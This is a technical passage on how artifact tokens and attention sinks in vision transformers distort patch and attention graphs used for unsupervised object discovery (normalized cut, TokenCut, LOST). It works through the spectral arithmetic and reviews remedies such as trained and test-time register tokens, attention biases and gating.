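The normalized cut requires nonnegative weights, so the maximum sets negative weights to zero. If two patches point in the same direction and one has 7.5 times the norm of the other, it also has 7.5 times the degree. In the example, the artifact token has more than four times the degree of a background patch.

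Ordinary patches contribute only about a third of that degree. The edge between two artifact tokens has a weight of 7.5², or 56.25, and 21 such edges, including the token's edge to itself, add up to 1,181. The 879 ordinary patches add the other 659. If the cosine between artifact tokens and ordinary patches were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the artifact token's degree would fall to 1,181, compared with 420 for a background patch, and all its edges would be to artifact tokens.

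A token can have a very high degree and still belong to an isolated cluster. Degree alone therefore does not show whether a token connects the rest of the image, which matters for the cut.

### Attention graphs

In an attention graph, the softmax exponentiates the query–key scores, so a key that scores 4 higher than another receives about 55 times as much attention. A token can score high with a long key vector or, like the first token in Llama 3 8B, with a short one that is well aligned with most queries.

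The rows of the attention matrix A all sum to one, so tokens differ only in their column sums. Let cᵢ be the sum of column i. A simple way to make the graph undirected is to average the attention in both directions, W = (A + Aᵀ)/2. The degree of token i is then half its row sum plus half its column sum:

dᵢ = (1 + cᵢ)/2

Suppose each of 100 tokens, including the sink itself, gives 60% of its attention to one sink. The sink's row sums to 1 and its column sums to 60, so its degree is (1 + 60)/2 = 30.5. The rows sum to 100 in total, as do the columns, so the graph's total degree is 100. The other 99 tokens share the remaining 69.5, an average degree of about 0.70. The sink's degree is more than 43 times that average.

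The sink also accounts for much of each other token's degree. If it spreads its own remaining attention evenly, its edge to each of them has a weight of about 0.302, which is 43% of that token's degree. With N tokens and a sink share of s, the sink has a fraction (1 + Ns)/(2N) of the total degree, which approaches s/2 as N grows. A sink share of 60% therefore gives the sink about 30% of the total degree, even in long inputs. These figures change in language models with a causal mask, because tokens can't attend to later positions.

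These weights measure attention, not the information that flows along an edge. The attention matrix doesn't include the value vectors, so a do-nothing sink has the same degree as a broadcast sink that receives equal attention.

A hub in the attention graph can look ordinary in a patch graph. In the large DINOv2 model, for example, Baxevanakis and colleagues saw high-attention patches with normal norms. A possible explanation comes from Jiang and colleagues, who saw the highest patch norm in the same model drop in the last layer. The drop made artifact tokens hard to distinguish at the output, so the researchers identified them one layer earlier. A patch could therefore enter the last layer with a high norm, attract attention there and leave with an ordinary norm.

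Most attention maps of vision transformers show only the class token's attention to each patch, which is a single row of the attention matrix. A bright patch in such a map is a hub only if many other tokens also attend to it. For Swin and PVT, which have no class token, Baxevanakis and colleagues averaged the attention from all tokens. That average is the column sum divided by the number of tokens, so it measures incoming degree.

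### Keys, queries, values and outputs

Whether an artifact token stands out can depend on the choice of feature vector. The network normalizes token vectors before the attention step, so an artifact token is no longer unusually long there and points mainly in the direction u that all artifact tokens share. Its key is then close to Wₖu and its value close to Wᵥu, where Wₖ and Wᵥ are the learned key and value maps. Either map can stretch u, shrink it or turn it toward the other patches, so a token with a high output norm may not have a long key.

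Darcet and colleagues plotted the scores that LOST uses to expand its seed for OpenCLIP. Artifacts appeared as spots in the background when the scores came from keys or queries, but not when they came from values. They suggest that the artifact tokens lie in the null space of the value map, the set of vectors that the map sends to zero. This would make Wᵥu close to zero while Wₖu stays large. They left the reason for future work, but a do-nothing sink would need this combination.

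Jiang and colleagues also found that OpenCLIP's values suppress much of the background noise. Values may be noisier in models with broadcast sinks, such as the largest DINOv2 model. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on values for OpenCLIP and DeiT-III but on keys for DINOv2, and this difference in features affects comparisons between the models.

Artifact tokens are not the only reason these features perform differently. The original DINO has no artifact tokens, but Siméoni and colleagues still scored 31 points lower with its queries than with its keys.

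LOST and TokenCut join the keys of all heads in the last layer into one vector, so the dot product of two patches is the sum of their dot products in the separate heads. Heads whose keys have larger norms contribute more to this sum. Cosine similarity doesn't correct for this, because it divides by the norms of the joined vectors and not by the norms within each head. A few heads can therefore determine most of the edges.

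*Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) proposes Object-DINO, which builds the graph only from heads that respond to objects, including heads in earlier layers. With DINOv2, the paper reports gains over TokenCut of 9.5, 12.4 and 7.8 points on three benchmarks. Lin and colleagues could not reproduce gains of this size. In their VOC07 runs, Object-DINO changed the scores of three DINOv2 models by −3.4 to +1.3 points.

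Studies also disagree about whether to use keys or the final output vectors. *DINOv3* reports TokenCut scores on outputs, although it notes that keys gave the best results for the original DINO. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, outputs worked better than keys for every model except MAE, which learns by reconstructing masked parts of images. Lin and colleagues ran TokenCut on both and found that neither was consistently better. The table gives their CorLoc scores on VOC07.

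| Model | Keys | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| DINOv2, base | 47.7 | 42.1 |
| DINOv2, large | 46.4 | 36.8 |
| DINOv3, small | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| DINOv3, base | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| DINOv3, large | 39.9 | 48.6 |

In DINOv2, outputs become worse relative to keys as the model grows. In DINOv3, which was trained with register tokens, outputs score higher than keys at every size. This pattern is consistent with artifact tokens distorting the large DINOv2 model's output graph more than its key graph. But something else must also affect the comparison, because the base DINOv2 model has no artifact tokens and still scores 5.6 points lower with outputs than with keys.

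### Normalized cuts on attention and on features

Judging by the arithmetic, a strong sink should make an attention graph hard to cut. In *Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways*, Zhang, Yunis and Maire (2023) found that the normalized cut performs much worse on attention than on features, but they did not test whether sinks were the reason.

They used the small DINO model and the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC. They computed several eigenvectors for each image, grouped the patches into regions with k-means, and matched each region to the true label it overlapped most. The mean intersection over union between regions and labels was 0.73 for a graph of the final features and 0.58 for the final attention matrix. Running k-means directly on the features, without a graph, scored 0.74.

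Zhang and colleagues concluded that the normalized cut is highly sensitive to the underlying graph. They also tried averaging the attention matrices of all layers into one graph, but this often produced an ill-conditioned matrix for which they could not solve the eigenvector problem. They did not trace either problem to particular tokens.

Artifact tokens probably don't explain the lower score, since the original DINO has none and Darcet and colleagues saw no isolated peaks in its attention maps. The class token could still be a sink, because those maps show only the attention it gives to patches, not the attention it receives.

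The attention matrices of DINO do contain enough information for a good segmentation. Zhang and colleagues' method searches for one set of patch coordinates that fits the attention graphs of all layers and heads at once. It scored 0.78 on the same model, higher than any result from the final features. The final attention matrix may therefore have done poorly because it comes from a single layer.

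Another possible cause is that queries and keys encode different information from values. Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of graph in the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. Graphs based on query–key products mostly grouped patches by location, such as left and right or top and bottom, while graphs based on the similarity of values grouped them by type of object. On COCO-Stuff, a benchmark for labeling every region of an image, the value graph scored 25.4% and the query–key graph 12.4%. When the task also required separating objects on the left from those on the right, the query–key graph scored higher, at 10.1% compared with 5.1% for the value graph. If DINO divides information in a similar way, its attention graph would match object labels less well than its feature graph even without a sink.

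## What a hub or an isolated cluster does to a cut

A hub adds edges that the correct cut has to sever, which increases that cut's total weight. An isolated cluster has almost no edges to the rest of the graph, so cutting it off can have a lower total weight than the correct cut. Small graphs with weights invented for illustration show how strong each effect has to be before the partition fails.

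### A hub between two groups

Suppose two groups of m tokens each are connected only through a hub. Every token has edges of total weight d to the rest of its group and one edge of weight w to the hub. Without the hub, the cut between the groups would have weight zero.

An ordinary token has degree d + w, and the hub has degree 2mw. The hub has to go on one side of the cut, say with group 2. The cut then severs the hub's m edges to group 1, which weigh mw in total. Group 1 has volume m(d + w), while group 2 and the hub together have volume m(d + w) + 2mw = m(d + 3w). Separating the groups therefore costs

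Ncut = w/(d + w) + w/(d + 3w)

A useless alternative is to split off a single token. The first fraction is then 1, and the second is tiny because the rest of the graph has a large volume, so the value of this cut is just over 1 for any w.

The two cuts have about the same value when w² − 2wd − d² = 0, or w/d = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. With d = 1 and w = 1, separating the groups gives 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 and is the better cut. With w = 3, it gives 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.05. If each group has 50 tokens, splitting off one token gives 1.006, so the useless cut now has the lower value.

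In an attention graph symmetrized by averaging both directions, this threshold corresponds to a sink share of about 83%. A token that sends a share s of its attention to the sink receives almost none in return, so w ≈ s/2. Attention within the group flows both ways, so d = 1 − s. The ratio w/d = s/(2(1 − s)) reaches 2.41 at s = 2√2 − 2 ≈ 0.83. Direct links between the groups lower the threshold. If 10% of each token's ordinary weight goes to the other group, it falls to w/d = 2, a sink share of 80%.

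Figures from Barbero and colleagues show that most heads in Llama 3.1 405B are near or above this threshold. The model's average share over all heads is at least 63%, and at 63% the cut value for separating two otherwise unconnected groups would be about 0.70. A causal mask would change these figures too.

A patch graph with capped edge weights is much further from the threshold. If 20 artifact tokens link to every patch with weight 1, they add 20 to the degree of an object patch that already has 200 links, a ratio of 0.1.

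Even with raw dot products, a hub does not necessarily determine the cut. In the earlier example with 180 object patches and 21 artifact tokens, the cut around the object would have a value of 0.135, compared with 0.40 for the cut around the artifact tokens. Neither cut severs the edges among the artifact tokens, which make up most of those tokens' degree.

### Why the eigenvector can still find the groups

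Spectral methods compute the second eigenvector, not the exact minimum, and a hub affects the two differently. In the two-group graph, let y be 1 in the first group, −1 in the second and 0 at the hub. For a token in the first group, the left side of (D − W)y = λDy is (d + w) − d = w, and the right side is λ(d + w). At the hub, the contributions of the two groups cancel. The vector is therefore an eigenvector, with

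λ = w/(d + w)

If the edges within each group are evenly spread, every other nonzero eigenvalue is at least 1, so this vector remains the second eigenvector however strong the hub becomes. At w = 3, the exact minimum splits off one token, but the eigenvector still separates the groups.

In *Bipartition of graphs based on the normalized cut and spectral methods*, Perera and Mizoguchi (2012) constructed graphs on which the exact minimum normalized cut and the eigenvector give different partitions, and presented these as failures of the spectral method. With a uniform hub, though, the eigenvector gives the more useful partition.

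The hub does, however, shrink the gap between the second eigenvalue and the next one. Suppose the groups have some internal structure, and the weakest internal split of a group on its own has eigenvalue μ. Adding the hub changes that eigenvalue to (w + μd)/(d + w), so the gap is

μd/(d + w)

With w = 3d, only a quarter of the original gap remains. The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds an eigenvector's rotation by the size of the disturbance divided by the gap, so a smaller gap gives less protection against noise.

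Noise in the edges between ordinary tokens does less harm than you would expect from the smaller gap, because the hub also reduces those edges' share of each token's degree. Variation in the hub's own edges keeps its full effect, so a strong hub is most harmful when some tokens have much stronger edges to it than others.

### The same hub with different edges

The table shows how uneven hub edges affect the eigenvalues when the groups are large. Each token has an ordinary weight of 1, with 0.8 spread evenly over its own group and 0.2 spread evenly over the other. The hub has total degree 2m, and its edges are distributed in different ways.

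| Hub edges | Eigenvalue of the group split | Lowest eigenvalue of any other split | What the second eigenvector separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hub | 0.40 | 1.00 | The two groups |
| Weight 1 to every token | 0.70 | 1.00 | The two groups |
| Weight 2 to half the tokens in each group | 0.60 | 0.57 | Tokens with and without a hub edge |
| Weight 2 to every token in one group | 0.24 | 1.00 | The two groups |

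In the third row, the hub keeps the second eigenvector from separating the two groups. Swapping the groups leaves the graph unchanged, and Perera and Mizoguchi show that in a graph with this kind of symmetry, an eigenvector whose eigenvalue occurs only once must be odd or even. An odd vector has opposite values in the two groups and so separates them, while an even vector has the same values in both and can only separate one half of each group from the other half. The even vector becomes the second eigenvector once the hub's edges have a weight of about 1.5.

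This reversal depends on the direct links between the groups. If the hub were the only connection between them, the odd vector would always come first in this example, although its values would be closer to zero at the tokens with hub edges.

The last row shows that a hub can also help. If the group with hub edges is the background, the hub increases the background's volume without adding edges that the correct cut must sever. The value of the cut between object and background falls from 0.40 to 0.24. The entries of the second eigenvector also become more than five times larger on the object than on the background, which suits TokenCut's rule for choosing the foreground.

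All three hubs have the same degree, so predicting the damage requires knowing which tokens a hub links to as well as how much weight it has.

### An isolated cluster in TokenCut's graph

Suppose an image of 900 patches has 200 object patches, 680 background patches and 20 artifact tokens. The artifact tokens resemble only one another, so in TokenCut's graph they have edges of weight 1 among themselves and 0.00001 to every other patch. The object patches all link to one another, and 1% of the possible links between object and background patches are above the threshold.

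| Patches cut off | Weight of severed edges | Volume of those patches | Ncut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 artifact tokens | 0.176 | 400 | 0.0004 |
| 200 object patches | 1,360 | 41,360 | 0.036 |

Cutting off the artifact tokens gives a cut value about 80 times lower. The normalized cut doesn't prevent this, because its penalty for small sets depends on how much of their volume crosses the cut, and nearly all of the artifact tokens' volume stays inside the cluster.

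Even one isolated patch can cause this problem, because TokenCut gives each patch an edge of weight 1 to itself. Cutting off a patch with no other link above the threshold can give a cut value of about 0.009, a quarter of the value for cutting out the object.

This advantage disappears if the isolation is even slightly imperfect. If just 15 of the 17,600 possible links between the 20 artifact tokens and the other 880 patches exceed the threshold, separating the artifact tokens has a higher cut value than separating the object. An average of one outside link per artifact token raises the value to about 0.048. A small change in the similarity threshold can therefore change which cut has the lowest value.

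When separating the artifact tokens from the rest gives the lowest normalized cut, the split that isolates the object moves to the third eigenvector, which TokenCut doesn't use. A method that makes several groups from several eigenvectors could still find the object, but one of its groups would contain the artifact tokens.

If twenty artifact tokens were also unlike one another, each would be a separate near-isolated node, and the object would drop to the 22nd eigenvector. This is less likely, since artifact tokens in the same image are nearly parallel.

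### How TokenCut and LOST choose the wrong patches

TokenCut assumes that the object is less connected than the background, and an isolated cluster fits that assumption better than a real object does.

In the example, the artifact tokens have a volume of 400 and the other patches have a volume of about 505,000. Because Σᵢ dᵢyᵢ must be zero, the entries of the second eigenvector are about 1,260 times larger in magnitude on the artifact tokens than on the other patches. Splitting at the mean separates the artifact tokens from the other patches, and the largest absolute entry marks them as the foreground.

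TokenCut then keeps only the connected region around the largest entry. If the artifact tokens are scattered, this region may be a single patch, whose box would be far too small to match an ordinary object. Darcet and colleagues found that artifact tokens appear more often near the edges of the image than in the center, so the box will often also be in the wrong place.

LOST reaches a similar result without an eigenvector. Suppose the artifact tokens have positive dot products with one another and negative ones with all other patches. The algorithm then goes wrong at each step:

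1. An artifact token has degree 20, compared with about 207 for an object patch, so it becomes the first seed.
2. The 100 patches of lowest degree include all 20 artifact tokens and 80 object patches, but only the artifact tokens link to the seed.
3. All ordinary patches have negative dot products with these seeds, so LOST marks only the artifact tokens.
4. The final box covers the first seed and any artifact tokens connected to it in the image.

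An artifact token that links to every patch does much less harm to LOST. It has the highest possible degree, so it can't become the seed in this example. Twenty such tokens add 20 to the degree of every ordinary patch, so their ranking by degree doesn't change. LOST may still mark the artifact tokens as part of the object at the end, but it discards those that don't touch the region around the seed.

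Some bad boxes have causes other than a hub or an isolated cluster. Wang and colleagues saw TokenCut, using the original DINO, which has no artifact tokens, select the largest salient part of an image when the labeled object was something else. TokenCut and LOST also missed one of two overlapping objects, and neither could handle occlusion. Lin and colleagues show boxes from DINOv2 and DINOv3 that run along two borders of the image, which they attribute to a few dominant feature directions shared by all patches. An isolated artifact token would instead produce a very small box.

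### Uneven degrees and dangling sets

Statisticians have studied similar failures in social networks, where degrees vary widely. They usually use the stochastic block model, in which the probability of an edge depends only on the groups of its two nodes. A degree-corrected version also gives each node a parameter for how many edges it tends to have, so a high-degree node has more edges but is still more likely to connect within its own group.

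Uneven degrees of this kind are not a serious obstacle. *Regularized Spectral Clustering under the Degree-Corrected Stochastic Blockmodel* (2013) finds that higher-degree nodes are easier to cluster. It also explains why plots of the eigenvectors often look like stars, with each group forming a ray from the origin and higher-degree nodes lying farther out. These eigenvectors come from the symmetric Laplacian. Their entries are √dᵢ times those of y, so the form used by Shi and Malik already removes the effect.

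An attention sink does not fit this model because its edges are largely independent of the groups, so the favorable result for high-degree nodes does not apply to it.

Low-degree nodes cause more trouble. According to *Impact of regularization on Spectral Clustering* (2013), earlier theory often excluded them by assuming that the smallest degree grows at least as fast as a power of log n, where n is the number of nodes. *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance* (Zhang and Rohe, 2018) studies what happens when a graph has many weakly connected nodes.

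A g-dangling set is a set of g nodes that form a tree and connect to the rest of the graph by exactly one edge. The conductance of a cut is the weight of the severed edges divided by the volume of the smaller side, where volume is the sum of the node degrees. The tree's g − 1 internal edges each count twice toward its volume and the outside edge counts once, so the volume is 2g − 1. Cutting the outside edge therefore gives a conductance of 1/(2g − 1).

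For comparison, take two groups of equal size, with edge probability p within a group and q between groups. Separating them has conductance q/(p + q). A dangling set has a lower conductance whenever

g > p/(2q) + 1

If edges are ten times as likely within a group as between groups, cutting off as few as seven dangling nodes scores better than the correct cut, whatever the size of the graph.

Zhang and Rohe prove that in sparse random graphs with many weakly connected nodes, the expected number of dangling sets grows in proportion to the number of nodes. They also prove that Q such sets produce at least Q/2 eigenvalues below 1/(g − 1) if the rest of the graph is large enough. The eigenvector for a useful cut can then come after many others that each pick out only a few nodes.

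The same problem appeared in real networks. The researchers hid half of the edges in 37 networks and clustered the rest. Ordinary spectral clustering tended to cut off sets of a few hundred nodes or fewer. In some cases, none of the hidden edges were inside the smaller set, so the apparent cluster was an accident of which edges were hidden. Adding a small weight between every pair of nodes gave more balanced partitions. TokenCut's floor weight has the same form but is too small to prevent the isolated-cluster failure.

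An isolated group of artifact tokens distorts a conductance-based cut in the same way as a dangling set, but more strongly. A dangling tree of 20 nodes has a conductance of 1/39, or about 0.026. Twenty patches that all link to one another and to themselves, with one outside link of weight 1, have a conductance of 1/401, or about 0.0025.

However, dangling sets and artifact tokens have different causes. Dangling sets arise by chance when edges are sparse, whereas a patch in the TokenCut example has more than 500 links on average. Artifact tokens come from the network's own computation and can recur across images. The theory explains why a cut tends to separate a small, weakly connected set, but its estimate of how often such sets occur does not apply to patch graphs.

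### Hubness in nearest-neighbor graphs

Hubs can also appear without artifact tokens or attention sinks, simply because the data have many dimensions. A k-nearest-neighbor graph links each point to the k points closest to it. In high dimensions, a few points appear in very many of these neighbor lists, and others appear in none. Researchers call this effect hubness and the points that appear in no list antihubs. *scikit-hubness* (2019) presents software for measuring and reducing hubness. It credits Radovanović and colleagues with describing the effect in 2010 and lists clustering among the tasks that hubness can harm.

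*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) explains that hubs can form because distances between random points become nearly equal in high dimensions. In its example with 300 dimensions, most pairs are about 25 units apart and none are closer than 20. A point slightly nearer to the average of the data is slightly nearer to almost every other point, so it appears in many points' neighbor lists without being truly similar to them.

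Researchers measure hubness by how often each point appears in other points' neighbor lists. *GICDM* (2026) describes one measure for the 1% of points that appear most often and another for the share of antihubs. Both increase with dimension in random Gaussian data.

In a k-nearest-neighbor graph, as in an attention graph, every point has the same outgoing degree, but incoming degrees can vary. But a single hub can take only one of a point's k links, equivalent to a sink share of 10% when k = 10. To reach the 83% threshold, at least nine of the ten neighbors would have to be hubs shared by both groups. Ordinary hubness is therefore much less likely than a strong attention sink to make the correct cut score worse than a useless one.

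Antihubs can cause the opposite problem. Some graphs keep a link between two points only if each is in the other's neighbor list. An antihub then has no links, so separating it from the rest of the graph cuts none.

Hubness probably does not affect LOST and TokenCut, which link patches by a similarity threshold rather than by rank. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) reports that hubness occurs in nearest-neighbor graphs but not in threshold graphs of the same data, for reasons that remain unclear. This can't be a general rule, because an artifact token that links to every patch is a hub in a threshold graph too. Still, the finding suggests that high dimension alone is a poor explanation for hubs in these patch graphs.

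High dimension probably does not cause attention sinks either. Nielsen and colleagues do not expect this kind of hub when a model compares queries with keys, because a token can attend only to the tokens in its context.

They also found hubs that do no harm. When a language model predicts the next token, common tokens such as "the" and the comma are among the ten most likely in a very large number of contexts. On one collection of texts, Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% when it was not. These hubs reflect how often words occur, so removing them would discard useful information.

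## Register tokens: moving the hub out of the image

Artifact tokens distort a patch graph because they occupy patch positions. Deleting them would remove the hub or the isolated cluster but leave holes in the image. Darcet and colleagues instead gave the network a few extra input tokens with no image content, called register tokens. The high norms then form in the registers, and the patches keep their local content. Researchers can train a model with registers from the start or add one to a trained model at test time.

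### Trained registers

Adding registers changes the network as follows:

1. After the first linear map has turned the patches into tokens, the network adds a few more tokens to the sequence. Training sets their starting vectors, as it does for the class token, so they are the same for every image.
2. The registers pass through every layer with the other tokens, and they give and receive attention like any patch.
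3. After the last layer, the network discards the registers. Only the class token and the patches serve as output, both in training and in use.

The training objective never uses the registers' output directly, so the model learns a role for them without explicit supervision. Burtsev and colleagues had used similar memory tokens for machine translation in 2020.

Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models with and without registers. Adding registers eliminated the separate group of high-norm patches in all three. In DINOv2, only the registers had very high norms.

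The team trained the large DINOv2 model with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to clear the visible artifacts from the attention maps, and it brought most of the improvement in segmentation and depth estimation. ImageNet accuracy kept rising with more registers. The team settled on four, which adds less than 2% to the computation, while sixteen would add as much as 6%. The number of parameters barely changes in either case.

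Probes show that the register takes over the artifact tokens' content. Without registers, a probe recognized the type of aircraft in 73.3% of images from an artifact token and in 15.5% from a normal patch. With one register, the figures were 71.1% from the register and 14.5% from a patch.

With registers, the patches that would have become artifact tokens also seem to hold about as much local content as the rest. In a model without registers, a probe found the position of normal patches 66.3% of the time. In a model with four registers, it did so 65.8% of the time for all patches, including those that would have become artifact tokens. Pixel reconstruction results were equally close.

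In the earlier invented image of 900 patches, the 21 artifact tokens would thus become ordinary background patches. With raw dot products as edge weights, their degree would fall from 1,841 to 432, the same as other background patches, while object patches would have degree 108. In TokenCut's graph, the 21 patches would no longer form an isolated cluster but would join the other 699 background patches, so cutting them off would no longer give a lower normalized cut than cutting out the object.

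Gains in classification are weaker evidence that registers work by removing artifacts. In Baxevanakis and colleagues' tests of the released DINOv2 models, registers raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points at all four sizes. The small and base models gained about as much as the largest one, although they had no artifact tokens to remove. Discarding the registers at the output seems to lose little, since accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points when the team added the registers' vectors to a classifier's input.

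### LOST scores with trained registers

Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on each pair of models in 2023. The table gives CorLoc scores.

| Model | Registers | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | None | 35.3 | 40.2 | 26.9 |
| DINOv2, large | Four | 55.4 | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| DeiT-III, base | None | 11.7 | 13.1 | 10.7 |
| DeiT-III, base | Four | 27.1 | 32.7 | 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP, base | None | 38.8 | 44.3 | 31.0 |
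| OpenCLIP, base | Four | 37.1 | 42.0 | 27.9 |

Registers raised DINOv2's VOC07 score by 20.1 points and more than doubled DeiT-III's, but both models still scored below the original DINO, which scored 61.9 without registers. DeiT-III remained almost 35 points below DINO, so it must have other problems as a source of patch graphs.

OpenCLIP is the exception. Registers removed its high-norm patches, but its scores fell slightly on all three test sets. This is probably because LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, which already suppress the artifact tokens, so there was little for registers to improve. Values do not suppress the artifacts this well in every model, since LOST also used values in DeiT-III and registers helped a great deal there.

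This explains why OpenCLIP did not improve, but not why it got worse. The models with and without registers came from separate training runs, so the loss of 1.7 to 3.1 points may be ordinary variation between runs. Separating the effect of a register from that of retraining would require adding the register without changing the model's weights.

### Adding a register to a finished model

Jiang and colleagues did this with register neurons, the few feed-forward units that place the artifact tokens. The first two steps of their method are needed only once per model:

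1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch whose norm exceeds a threshold, which they set to 75 for OpenCLIP and 150 for DINOv2.
2. For each neuron in the layers up to the point where the high norms appear, average its activation over the marked patches. Keep the neurons with the highest averages, 10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in the large DINOv2 model.
3. For each new image, add one extra token to the input, with a vector of zeros.
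4. As the image passes through the network, find each register neuron's highest activation, copy it to the extra token, and set the neuron's activation to zero at all other tokens.

The extra token then takes on the high norm and attracts the attention that artifact tokens would have received. Its starting vector hardly matters, since random values or the average of the patches worked as well as zeros.

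Jiang and colleagues tested the method on the released large DINOv2 model and compared the results with those of the released version that has four trained registers. No OpenCLIP model with trained registers was available.

| Model | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 32.2 | 36.8 | 25.4 |
| DINOv2, large, four trained registers | 56.2 | 60.2 | 42.3 |
| DINOv2, large, one test-time register | 53.8 | 57.9 | 41.9 |
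| OpenCLIP | 30.8 | 35.9 | 23.4 |
| OpenCLIP, one test-time register | 30.9 | 35.9 | 23.6 |

The test-time register raised DINOv2's VOC07 score by 21.6 points, about 90% of the gain from trained registers. The baseline differs from the 35.3 in the earlier table partly because Darcet and colleagues trained their own DINOv2 on a smaller dataset.

This is stronger evidence against artifact tokens than a comparison of two separately trained networks, because the weights stay the same. But the edit also silences the register neurons at ordinary patches, where they may make a small contribution. The edited and unedited models may also have used different features, since each score is the best of several.

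OpenCLIP's scores barely changed, which fits the explanation based on its value vectors and suggests that the earlier decline came from retraining. But its attention maps improved with a test-time register. When Jiang and colleagues used the class token's attention to segment the main object, the register raised the mean intersection over union from 34.7% to 40.0%. Artifact tokens had therefore distorted OpenCLIP's attention, even though they hardly affected the graph that LOST used.

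The extra token also preserves OpenCLIP's accuracy, which fell by about 20% when Jiang and colleagues silenced the register neurons everywhere. With the token, zero-shot accuracy (how often the model classifies images correctly by matching them to text labels, without further training) stayed at 71.3% in the base model and 76.4% in the large one.

Another experiment by the same team shows why moving an artifact token does more than hiding it. CLIP can misclassify an object if someone writes a misleading word on it, and such attacks succeeded in 50.5% of cases. When the researchers moved the artifact tokens onto the patches with the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, almost the same as the 7.6% they got by covering the writing in the image. An artifact token therefore removes much of its patch's effect on the result. Shortening its vector afterwards would correct the norm but not restore the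 lost content.

Spreading the activations over as many as five test-time registers barely changed their combined contribution to the other tokens, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.985 to that of a single register. For the model with four trained registers, Jiang and colleagues built one artificial token from the largest entry in each dimension, and its contribution had a cosine similarity of 0.834 to that of the original four. Trained registers thus seem to mainly hold large activations, but they also do something more, since Darcet and colleagues had noticed that some of them attend to different objects in a scene.

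The method still needs a norm threshold and a range of layers for each new model, and most of the tests covered only DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. It also moves the high norm to a different token without removing it from the network. Jiang and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the register with a bias in the attention step, although they called this version preliminary.

### Attention biases and gating

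The team behind *DINOv3* compared registers with two kinds of bias in a model of 7 billion parameters. An attention bias adds one learned key k′ and one learned value v′ to each attention step, so the formula becomes

softmax(Q[Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′]

Every token can give attention to this extra entry, but the entry has no query and never updates. It works like a register that receives attention without giving any. The other remedy, which the team calls value gating, leaves the softmax alone and adds a learned vector v′ to the output:

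softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V + v′

The table shows the results after 150,000 training steps. ADE20K is a benchmark for labeling every region of an image, scored by mean intersection over union.

| Remedy | High-norm patches | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Present | 86.4 | 53.2 |
| Four registers | Removed | 86.6 | 53.0 |
| Attention bias | Some remained | 86.5 | 52.7 |
| Value gating | No clear outliers, but higher norms overall | 86.3 | 52.2 |

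The team chose registers, which removed the high-norm patches most cleanly and gave the best ImageNet accuracy. The accuracy differences are small, though, and the model with no remedy scored highest on ADE20K. The comparison also omits object discovery, so it can't show how well either kind of bias would repair a patch graph.

The formulas suggest that attention biases and value gating affect an attention graph differently. An attention bias absorbs excess attention outside the tokens, so the tokens' attention weights in each row sum to less than one. The bias is not a node unless the person building the graph adds it as one. Value gating can supply the constant update that many broadcast sinks provide, but each row of attention still has to sum to one over the tokens, so a head with no relevant target would still need a sink.

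Registers also leave another kind of outlier in place. In the 7-billion-parameter models, a few feature dimensions had extremely large values in all patches, even with registers. These dimensions can make all patches look alike, but would not turn any one patch into a hub. If each patch vector combines a shared part of length 2 with a perpendicular part of its own of length 1, the cosine between any two patches is between 0.6 and 1, so TokenCut's threshold of 0.2 would link every pair. *DINOv3* recommends applying the model's final normalization, which shrinks these dimensions, before using the features.

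Gating can also mean multiplying a head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1, which lets the head contribute almost nothing without needing a sink. Fesser and colleagues trained large vision transformers with this kind of gate, using a label-free method called LeJEPA. They counted a sink whenever at least 90% of the tokens in a head each gave half or more of their attention to the same token.

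The gate reduced do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Under a stricter count that required all tokens to give at least half their attention to the sink, broadcast sinks still rose from 0.02 to 1.56 per image. Gating would therefore give an attention graph more hubs, even though it removes the need for do-nothing sinks.

Registers and gates worked better together than alone for dense prediction. In a separate set of models, each trained three times, the ADE20K score was 16.6% for the baseline, 18.7% with registers, 18.6% with gates and 20.0% with both. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed.

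Fesser and colleagues also tried to move the broadcast function out of the token sequence by adding a pathway that pools all tokens into one vector and returns it to each of them. They also penalized attention for sending every token the same update. The pooled vector is not a token, so it can't become a node. This cut the total number of sinks from 0.45 to 0.11 per image, but ImageNet accuracy dropped from 60.2% to 54.9%. Combining the pathway with gates raised accuracy to 60.6%, with 0.63 sinks per image, slightly more than in the baseline.

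### Registers as hubs in an attention graph

Registers solve the hub problem in a patch graph because they aren't patches. But an attention matrix has a row and a column for every token, including the registers.

In the largest DINOv2 model with four registers, Fesser and colleagues found that the registers took nearly all the attention that had gone to the class token and patch sinks. Most register sinks were do-nothing sinks and a smaller group were broadcast sinks, so the registers had taken over both roles.

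"Nearly all" probably refers only to the attention that goes to sinks. *A²* (2026), a study of how well vision transformers locate objects, reports that the class token in the same model gave 55% of its attention to the registers in the last layer. In the large model the registers' share also grew in the late layers, but in the small and base models it never exceeded the patches' share. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) reports shares of about 20% for the small DINOv2 model and 28.7% for DINOv3 at a similar scale.

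Even these lower shares would make the registers hubs. The table assumes that every token gives the registers the same share as the class token does, that the four registers receive equal amounts, and that attention is averaged over both directions to make the graph undirected.

| Model | Tokens | Attention to the four registers | Degree of a register relative to the average other token |
|---|---|---|---|
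| DINOv2, small | 261 | 20% | 7.8 times |
| DINOv3, small | 201 | 28.7% | 8.9 times |
| DINOv2, largest | 261 | 55% | 25 times |

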